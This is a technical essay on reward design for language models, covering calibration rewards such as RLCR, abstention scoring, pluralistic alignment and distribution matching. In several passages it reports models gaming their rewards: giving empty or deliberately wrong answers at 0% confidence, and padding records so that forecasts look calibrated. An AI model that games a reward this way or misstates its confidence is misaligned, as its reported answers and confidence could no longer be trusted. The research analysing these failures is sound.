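With a limited number of answers, a dishonest forecaster can have a lower calibration error than an honest one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never states the same number twice, so each forecast forms its own group with a single outcome, and the group's observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The measured error is therefore at least 1/3. Always stating 50% gives an error that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Putting similar forecasts into bins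 helps, but according to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), the honest forecaster's sampling error still grows with the square root of the number of bins.

Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that honest forecasts minimize. It picks a threshold at random, separates the forecasts below it from those above it, and adds up q − z on each side. It then squares the two sums, adds them and divides by the squared number of forecasts. Averaging over thresholds turns this into a sum over all pairs of forecasts, including each forecast paired with itself, of

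(1 − |q₁ − q₂|) × (q₁ − z₁) × (q₂ − z₂).

This is a fixed score for a batch, so this version of calibration is an expected reward on groups of outputs. But the incentive to state honest confidences is weak. In the example with easy and hard questions, they score only 0.09/T better than always stating 60% in a batch of T answers. With the Brier score, the advantage is 0.09 for any T.

The Brier score isn't itself a measure of calibration, because it doesn't fall to zero for a calibrated forecaster. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that the right forecast for a fair coin still scores 0.25 per toss.

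*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no sound and complete calibration measure can be exactly truthful when forecasts are made one at a time and each outcome is revealed before the next forecast. Suppose a forecaster states 50% for 100 coin tosses and 55 come up heads. It can make its record look perfectly calibrated by also stating 50% for ten later events that it knows won't happen, because 55 of 110 is exactly half.

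### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a language model can change whether its answer is right. If the only reward is a Brier reward, the model can get the highest possible score, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

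reward = z − (q − z)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The best confidence for any answer is still p. The expected reward is then p − p × (1 − p) = p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. On the three-answer prompt, "A, 50%" earns 0.25 on average, "B, 30%" earns 0.09, and a deliberate mistake at 0% earns 0.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With a bonus of 1 for correctness, "A, 50%" has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues prove that a right answer's penalty may exceed a wrong answer's penalty at the same confidence by no more than the bonus for correctness. This difference is 1 − 2q for the Brier score, so it never exceeds 1, but for the logarithmic score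 it is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler test. If a reward makes honest confidence optimal, designers only need to check that a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one as confidence approaches zero. The penalty for confident mistakes can therefore be unlimited. For example, a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, passes the test.

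Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs during training, so that the model would often be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
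|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness, then Brier reward on the whole output | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Correctness, then Brier reward on the confidence part | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

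The fifth row shows the deliberate mistake in practice. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. The model trained only for correctness nearly always stated 90% to 100% confidence. On one dataset, CommonsenseQA, it looked well calibrated because about 90% of its answers happened to be right.

Training with RLCR on mathematics cut the calibration error on math problems from 0.26 to 0.10, at almost the same accuracy. Accuracy on other tasks was 50.9%, compared with 52.5% after correctness-only training. The calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes assigns high confidence to several contradictory answers.

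The training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper score. Suppose all the outputs in a GRPO group give the same answer with slightly different confidences, all close to q. The Brier reward pushes confidence up in proportion to 1 − q if the answer is right, and down in proportion to q if it is wrong. These pushes balance on average when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is proportional to the same quantities, so both pushes become equally strong. Confidence then drifts toward 100% whenever the answer is right more than half the time. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both leave out this division.

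### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to leave the answer out of the training. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model write an answer, then treats that answer as fixed and trains only the confidence that follows. The model can't gain by answering badly, so the paper can safely use the logarithmic score, with confidences clipped slightly away from 0% and 100%.

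*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this step without reinforcement learning. It takes the probability that the model assigns to each confidence from 0 to 100 and minimizes the average squared error under those probabilities. This loss is an expected reward with its sign reversed, computed exactly instead of from samples. The best policy puts all its probability on the number closest to p. On five datasets, the average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

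### Where the comparisons disagree

Damani and colleagues also tested the logarithmic score. In a toy task of predicting random draws, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, as the theory predicts. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%. They concluded that the problem might not arise on many datasets.

Tan and colleagues did find it on real questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a similar version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed:

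| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness plus 2 × Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic | 63% | 42% | 21% |

With the full logarithmic score, a deliberate mistake earns more expected reward than a sincere attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, and with twice the Brier score the threshold is 50%. The relative losses in accuracy are largest on hard questions, which fits this explanation. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to 0.19 removes nearly all of the incentive to make deliberate mistakes, and accuracy recovers.

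The two groups' test questions differed. Damani and colleagues report accuracy on questions that included all the relevant paragraphs, where the model has less reason to give up. But Tan and colleagues found a large loss even on easy questions, so model size or other training details probably matter too.

A reward that is safe in theory can still work badly in training. On a set of difficult math problems, training with a reward of q or q + log(1 − q) gave 33% accuracy on the easiest group, compared with 53% when the reward was based on correctness alone.

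The groups also disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that RLCR scored lower than correctness-only training on math benchmarks, with 54.8% against 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.1% against 59.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The theorem rules out such a loss at the optimum, but not when training stops earlier. The expected reward with honest confidence is p², so raising accuracy on a question from 10% to 11% adds only about a fifth as much reward as it would under a correctness reward. That may slow learning on hard problems.

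Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and adds two penalties. One penalizes any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the other penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On the Llama model, accuracy rose to 56.7% and calibration error fell from RLCR's 0.29 to 0.25. But the added penalties make the reward no longer proper. If both have a weight of 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in an answer that is right half the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a bias toward caution that happens to offset the models' overconfidence.

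### Matching the frequencies of answers

It is harder to reward a model for giving each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right than to reward it for stating its confidence honestly. If answers A, B and C are right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average scores under a reward for correctness equal those probabilities. The only optimal policy is therefore to always answer A, which is right half the time. A model that gives the three answers at rates matching their probabilities is right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

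Subtracting the model's own probability from the reward changes the result. Each answer y then scores z − π(y), so the average scores are 0.5 − π(A), 0.3 − π(B) and 0.2 − π(C). All are zero when the frequencies match. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short derivation. The expected policy gradient is

the sum over y of π(y) × (z(y) − π(y)) × ∇log π(y) = the sum over y of (z(y) − π(y)) × ∇π(y),

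because π × ∇log π equals ∇π. The right side is minus half the gradient of the sum of (π(y) − z(y))², which is the Brier score for the whole distribution.

This is a derivative reward for the squared-distance goal, but the designer doesn't need to know the target, because the outcomes average to it. The goal has degree 2, so a fixed score for pairs of answers also works. Its expected value is accuracy minus half the chance that two draws agree, which is 0.38 − 0.19 = 0.19 for matching frequencies and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for always giving A. Inverse probability scaling has the same optimum, because it makes each answer's probability proportional to its average reward.

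Antunes and colleagues recommend this kind of reinforcement learning only when the developer sees the result of the chosen answer and nothing else. In their example, sending a court document to one office reveals whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been right. If the correct answer is known, training directly on the Brier score reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

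Matching frequencies makes sense when people will read the model's probabilities as its confidence, or when many users should not all get the same wrong answer. A single user who wants one answer is better off with "A, 50%". A model can also list several answers with a probability for each, as in the experiments by Puri and colleagues.

### When to decline to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The firm Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests AI models, points out that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards attempting every question. Tan and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Adam Kalai and coauthors, which pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected reward of

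p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For example, a penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%. "I don't know" is an output with a fixed score like any other, so an ordinary expected reward fully expresses this goal.

But the designer has to choose the threshold, and users may need different ones. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. This taught the model only whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. When they later asked it to state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

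Stating a confidence of 70% is equivalent to answering at every threshold below 70% and declining at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues show that when the rewards for different thresholds are averaged, a model can never raise its expected reward by misstating its confidence or answering wrongly on purpose. If each threshold t has a weight of 2 × (1 − t), the average equals RLCR's reward.

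Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. This rate would be a poor training target by itself, because a model that always declined would score a perfect 0%. The benchmark therefore also has a score that counts right answers and subtracts a penalty for wrong ones.

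## Matching or covering a population's views

Some questions have no correct answer, because people disagree about values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to handle such disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion (view A), 30% want an expansion with exemptions (view B) and 20% want to keep current car access (view C).

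- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable view in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of positions that a society considers acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model adopts a perspective on request, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model expresses each view as often as the population does, so it favors A in 50% of its answers, B in 30% and C in 20%.

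### Which kinds a fixed score can express

Overton pluralism is a linear goal because a grader can read one answer and count the reasonable views in it. An answer that presents views A, B and C scores 3, whatever the model tells other users. A model can therefore achieve Overton pluralism by giving the same complete answer every time.

Steerable pluralism is usually linear too. The requested perspective is part of the prompt, so the grader can score how faithfully each answer follows it. But residents over 65, for example, may disagree, and a model asked for their opinion would have to reproduce that disagreement to be faithful.

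Distributional pluralism fails the mixture test. Let a policy's value be minus the squared distance between its probabilities for answers A, B and C and the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Always giving A has value −0.38, always giving B −0.78 and always giving C −0.98. Mixing these three policies in the proportions 50–30–20 matches the shares exactly, so the mixture has value 0, the maximum. If the goal were linear, its value would be the weighted average, −0.62. The mixture is the only best policy and it is random, so no fixed score for individual answers can make it the unique optimum.

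The goal has degree 2, like the goal of matching answers to their chances of being right, so a fixed score for pairs of answers can express it.

Post-training tends to move models' answers away from the population's shares. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with those of US respondents to a global opinion survey, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. The distance rose from 0.37 before post-training to 0.53 afterward for Llama 2 13B, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.

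### Training one answer to cover many views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several perspectives at once. The model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarizes them in prose. A second model compares the list with a set of reference perspectives. Each answer gets a single reward that combines the share of reference perspectives it covers, the share of its own perspectives that are distinct, and a small bonus for correct formatting.

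Suppose an answer lists five perspectives, four of them distinct, and covers three of six references. Its coverage is 3/6 = 0.5 and its uniqueness is 4/5 = 0.8. Fu and colleagues let each reference match only once, because in a simpler method several versions of one idea could match the same reference. GRPO can use these rewards unchanged because each one depends on a single answer.

On a test of how well answers covered a set of reference perspectives, Qwen2.5-3B scored 16.6 before training, or 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without that request. A language model wrote the reference perspectives and people later reviewed them, so they may not include everything that a real population believes.

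Coverage also doesn't depend on how common each view is. Including a position with 2% support adds as much reward as including one with 60%, which may create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the answer could state how many people hold each view. A grader could check those figures in the same text, so the goal would remain linear.

### Why no KL strength reproduces the shares

A developer who wants to match the population might reward the model for agreeing with a randomly chosen resident. The average reward for each view is then its share, 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Without a penalty, the best policy is to always give A. With a KL penalty and a reference model that gives all three views equally often, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(share/β):

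| β | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.39 | 0.485 | 0.290 | 0.225 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.257 | 0.172 | 2.23 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Population | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

β must be 0.2/log(5/3), or about 0.39, to get the right ratio of A to B, and 0.1/log(3/2), or about 0.25, to get the right ratio of B to C. No single β gives both ratios, because the penalty turns differences between rewards into ratios of probabilities, and equal differences between shares don't correspond to equal ratios.

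The log-ratio reward would make 50–30–20 the optimum, but the developer would have to know the shares in advance.

### Preference collapse and matching

Reward models that learn from human comparisons already produce scores on a logarithmic scale. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, if people prefer A to B at odds of 5 to 3, the two scores differ by log(5/3). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a preference-matching policy as one that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. In the streets example, this gives a 50–30–20 split.

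The KL penalty distorts this result even when the reward model is perfect. With β = 1, the optimal probability of each view is proportional to its share multiplied by its probability under the reference model. If the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the trained model produces them with probabilities of about 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. If 51% of people prefer A to B but the reference model produces A only 1% of the time, the trained model still produces A only about 1% of the time.

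Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where one side's preferences practically disappear. They sampled pairs of responses from two real reference models and found that one response was often far more likely than the other. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since each additional token lowers a text's probability. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same family doesn't remove the bias, because the reference model still affects the target.

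To find a penalty that does work, they look for a function R such that maximizing

the sum over all answers of π(y) × (r(y) + R(π(y)))

makes π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). At the optimum, slightly raising any answer's probability must have the same effect on the total, so r + R + π × R′ must be the same for every answer. If the policy matches preferences, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

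R + π × R′ = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π × R. Integrating and dividing by π gives R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants don't change the best policy, because C₁ always adds the same amount to the expected reward and C₂/π adds C₂ once for every possible answer. This leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. The weight has to fit the scale of the rewards. If the reward model's scores were twice as large, the same bonus would give 66–24–11 instead of 50–30–20.

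Applying the bonus to all possible texts made a small model, OPT-1.3B, write unreadable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the bonus to texts to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and used the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

To test this version, they compared the relative probabilities of two responses under the trained model and the reward model. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, a large improvement, though the probabilities still did not match. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long. Like MARA, the method works on exact texts, so a view that has more good wordings than the others gets a larger share of the responses than its share of supporters.

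### What comparisons cannot reveal

Even perfect data on pairwise comparisons may not determine how many people favor each view. Suppose half of the people rank three views A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a 50–50 tie, and B is nobody's favorite. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every comparison is still a tie, but B is the favorite of one third of the people.

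Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of ambiguity in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* to show that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can always match the share of people who favor each option. Voting theorists call the rule that would match these shares random dictatorship, because it picks a person at random and adopts that person's favorite.

Kim and colleagues instead work out what share of the population could hold each view, given the pairwise comparisons, and build a policy from those shares. The policy chooses each view with a probability of at least a guaranteed fraction of its supporters' share. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and only a group that makes up the whole population could get its favorite chosen every time. A setting lets the developer move gradually from proportional representation toward the option that beats every other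 in a pairwise vote.

### Voting and random winners

Some researchers think a majority favorite should win outright. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training on human comparisons can fail to choose it. In the paper's example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Counting all pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Training on a Bradley-Terry reward follows this count, known as the Borda count, so without a penalty the model would choose red, even though three of the five people rank blue first.

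They recommend maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats in pairwise comparisons. If one option wins a majority against every other, it is called a Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 1. Blue is the Condorcet winner here.

Sometimes no option beats every other by majority. Suppose 30% of people rank the options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 55% to 45%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each option wins exactly half the time against this lottery. The lottery's probabilities differ from the shares of first choices, which are 30%, 45% and 25%.

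*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turns the same idea into a training objective. It looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest rival:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(an answer from π beats an answer from π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it is a maximal lottery. The win rate against any fixed rival is linear, but its minimum over all rivals is concave, so randomizing can raise that minimum. In the cycle example, a model that always gives A beats C only 30% of the time, while the lottery wins half the time against any rival.

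Nash learning therefore doesn't give minority preferences a proportional share of the model's responses. If 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, the model always gives A, and if two points of support move to B, it always gives B. Kim and colleagues consider this sensitivity a defect as well as a source of bias. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise win rates can guarantee a unique equilibrium matching the population's preferences, even when those preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

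Adding a KL penalty doesn't solve this. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. With two options and a uniform reference model, the ratio of A to B at that equilibrium is exp((p − ½)/β), where p is the share that prefers A. Matching a 51–49 split requires a β of about 0.25, but a 90–10 split requires about 0.18. So the penalty again has to vary from question to question.

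### The witness advantage

Even if the developer knows what share of the population holds each view and states those shares in the prompt, a model can still fail to sample from them. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. They then used GRPO to train the model to sample from distributions that the prompt describes.

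A natural reward compares the frequencies in a group of answers with the target. Suppose a group of ten contains A eight times, B twice and C not at all, and the target is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. If every answer gets a reward of −0.3, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which is also −0.3. Every answer then has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

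Arabi and colleagues divided 256 answers into four groups and compared the groups' scores. On most training targets, the typical error was the same after training as before. This reward is also the wrong objective, because it measures how closely a small sample resembles the target, and even a perfect sampler's small samples differ from the target by chance.

Their solution, the witness advantage, gives each answer its own reward:

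2 × (target share of its view − frequency of that view among the other answers).

For each A in the group of ten, seven of the other nine answers are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 7/9) = −0.56. Each B gets 2 × (0.3 − 1/9) = 0.38. After GRPO subtracts the mean of −0.37, each A has −0.19 and each B has 0.75, so training makes A less likely and B more likely. C gets no direct reinforcement until it appears in a group.

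On average, this reward equals 2 × (target − π(y)), the derivative reward for the squared-distance goal. The name comes from the witness function in statistics, which shows where two distributions differ.

Subtracting the group's mean introduces a small bias. With ordinary rewards, an answer doesn't affect the other answers' rewards, so the subtraction only rescales the average update. Here each answer affects the others through their frequencies. For groups of size G, the average update follows the gradient of

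−((G − 1)/G) × squared distance + (1/G) × chance that two draws agree.

The second term favors concentrating on fewer views. With a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, the optimum is about 52.8%, 29.4% and 17.8% for groups of eight, and 50.3%, 29.9% and 19.8% for groups of 64, the size Arabi and colleagues used. The bias matters most for small minorities. With three views and groups of eight, a view with less than about 5% support gets zero probability at the optimum.

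They trained on five families of distributions, such as biased coins, and tested the model on five others. The table shows the excess distance, which is the total variation distance minus what a perfect sampler would get from the same number of draws:

| Method | Excess distance | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.59 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
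| Best sampling temperature for each target | 0.48 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on target probabilities | 0.41 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.38 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training fit the training distributions better than the witness advantage did, but it damaged the model's other abilities. Training with the witness advantage still left most of the error on unfamiliar families. The trained model gave heads on the 0.5% coin 4% of the time, which is much better than 68% but still eight times too often.

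The method did better on opinions in a separate experiment, where the model trained on draws from urns and on survey results from different countries, with the probabilities in the prompt. On new prompts of both types, training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance. It removed 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about book preferences, and 56% to 69% when the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them. The model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 points.

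A simpler reward, which depends only on whether a view is too common or too rare, worked about as well except for rare outcomes. With groups of 64, it keeps raising the probability of an outcome with a 0.1% target until it reaches about 1.1%. To represent small minorities accurately, the reward must therefore also depend on the size of the mismatch.

### How far distribution matching generalizes

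Many questions have no survey data, so a model would have to learn a population's views on them from surveys on other questions. Jo (2026) tested this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One dataset contained 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Training moved the model's probability for each answer option directly toward the share of respondents who chose it, using the supervised log-likelihood objective instead of reinforcement learning.

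Jo measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is larger for a mistake between options that are further apart, such as "a top priority" and "should not be done". The error fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions. Choosing the best sampling temperature separately for each question gave an error of 0.11, but that requires the survey results for the test questions.

Training on one topic nearly always improved the match on other topics, especially related ones. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions.

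Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people answer prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." On new questions, training reduced the total variation distance between the model's answers and the public's by only 0.07, to 0.67. For about 20% of these questions, the trained model still produced none of the public's answers.

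As a side effect, training on the Pew surveys reduced the model's general knowledge, while training on *Family Feud* improved it. But the *Family Feud* model also cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without the punchline, perhaps because it had learned to stop after a few words. Jo has not tested any explanation for the difference, and the study covers only one small model.

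### Should a model mirror a population?

A model that matches a population's views also reproduces its errors and prejudices. If 20% of people believe a false medical claim, the model will repeat it to one user in five. Xiao and colleagues want models to match the population only on questions of opinion or preference. Even on those questions, Sorensen and colleagues note, a proportional model will express harmful views as often as the public does. They suggest first excluding unreasonable views, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Someone must also choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for a general assistant with users in many countries.

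A match with the whole population can hide serious errors about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, one of two equal-sized groups favors an option by 80% to 20%, and the other opposes it by the same margin. A model that reverses the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50–50 split. A good match can also be a coincidence. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Mongolia ranks second among 66 countries and regions in its agreement with one model's stated distribution because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, not because the model knows much about Mongolia.

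The strongest practical objection is that each user usually sees only one draw. A resident who asks about car-free streets might get an answer that favors C, with no sign that 80% of residents disagree. The answers are balanced only when taken together across all users. An Overton answer, which presents all three views and says how common they are, serves that resident better and needs no randomness. Sorensen and colleagues also consider randomness undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control, as in customer support.

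Distribution matching has a clearer use in simulations, where researchers draw many answers to stand in for survey respondents or for people who interact with one another. If they need only the percentage of people who would give each answer, they can ask the model to state it. *Speak vs. Know* cites earlier work in which stated distributions were consistently closer to human opinion than the model's answer probabilities, which tended to concentrate on one or two options. A developer can use an ordinary fixed reward to train a model to state these percentages. The reward applies a proper scoring rule to the stated percentages and the answer of a randomly chosen respondent.

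## Constraints, priorities and the worst-off group

A developer who doesn't want a model to mirror a population may still want it to serve every group in that population reasonably well. An ordinary average reward can measure how well the model serves one group, but combining the averages is difficult. A company faces the same difficulty if it wants the most helpful model whose average harm stays below a limit, or if it gives safety strict priority and compares helpfulness only between equally safe models.

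### When one reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward ranks policies in the same order as a goal of this kind, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Suppose the goal depends only on average safety and average helpfulness. Two policies with the same averages tie under the goal, so they must also tie under the single reward. An expected reward that gives equal values to policies whenever both averages match must be a weighted sum of those averages.

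A designer therefore only has to check whether some set of weights works. For the most common goals, it does so only in trivial cases:

| Goal | How it ranks policies | When a single reward gives the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | By harm while over the limit, by helpfulness once within it | All policies are within the limit, none gets below it, or harm and helpfulness give the same ranking |
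| Strict priority for safety | By safety, with helpfulness breaking ties | One of the two rewards never distinguishes policies, or they always give the same or opposite rankings |
| Highest minimum | By the lowest average of any group | One group's average is never above any other's |
| Number of targets met | By how many averages reach their thresholds | No threshold separates one policy from another |

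Unlike the other goals, strict priority satisfies the independence axiom, but it violates continuity. Suppose models L and M are both perfectly safe, L is more helpful, and N is unsafe. M ranks between L and N, but no mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M, because even a tiny share of N makes the mixture less safe than M.

A large weight on safety can still give the same best policy as strict priority on a single prompt. If unequal safety scores always differ by at least 0.01, and helpfulness scores by at most 1, any weight above 100 does this. But the weighted sum can rank other policies differently. With a weight of 101, a model with an average safety of 0.8999 and a helpfulness of 1 beats a model with 0.9000 and 0, while strict priority ranks the second model higher. Two policies rarely have exactly the same average safety during training, so under strict priority helpfulness would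 hardly ever affect the ranking.

### Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem

John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups of people in 1955. In Skalse and Abate's restatement, it has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function.
- The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function.
- If two lotteries have the same expected utility for every person, they have the same expected utility for the group.

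The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem about rewards has the same form, with rewards in place of people and policies in place of lotteries. It needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the distributions over them.

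These premises don't guarantee that the weights are positive. For example, a one-member group that always ranks lotteries in the opposite order to its member satisfies all three, with a weight of −1. Ruling this out requires a further premise, such as that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

Maximizing the lowest average is compatible with the premise about ties, because two options with the same averages also have the same lowest average. It conflicts with the premise that the group maximizes expected utility, which Diamond's coin-toss case also challenges.

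### Two groups and two answers

Suppose beginners and experts ask the same question, and the model can't tell them apart. Answer A is long and simple, B is short and technical, and C is wrong. Beginners score A, B and C as 3, 1 and 0, and experts score them as 0, 4 and 0.

| Policy | Beginners' average | Experts' average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
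| Always A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Even split of A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the model gives A with probability a and B otherwise, the beginners' average is 1 + 2a and the experts' is 4 − 4a. The first rises with a and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at a = 0.5.

If beginners have weight w and experts have weight 1 − w, the weighted score is 3w for A, 4 − 3w for B and 0 for C, so C is never optimal. The best policy is to always give B when w is below 2/3 and always give A when w is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, A and B both score 2, so every mixture of them is optimal and the even split is no better than the others.

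They do show how good the best policy is. A weighted average of the two groups' averages is never below the smaller of the two, so no policy can have a minimum above 2.

A KL penalty breaks the tie. With the example model as the reference and β = 1, the policy that maximizes the lower average minus the penalty gives A and B 48.3% of the time each, and C 3.4% of the time. Under the same penalty, this policy is also the only optimum for a fixed reward with a weight of about 0.58 on beginners, though the right weight depends on the reference model.

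### Fair on average or fair in every answer

The even split is fair only on average, since any single answer suits one group much better than the other. A designer could instead score each answer by how well it satisfies the less satisfied group and average those scores, which is an ordinary expected reward. A then scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so the even split scores only 0.5.

If there is also a compromise answer, D, that both groups score 1.5, this reward makes it optimal to always give D. No weighted sum of the groups' scores would do that, because D's weighted score is always 1.5, while at least one of A and B always has a weighted score of 2 or more. The theorem about weighted sums restricts functions of averages, but a fixed score for a single output can combine the groups' opinions in any way.

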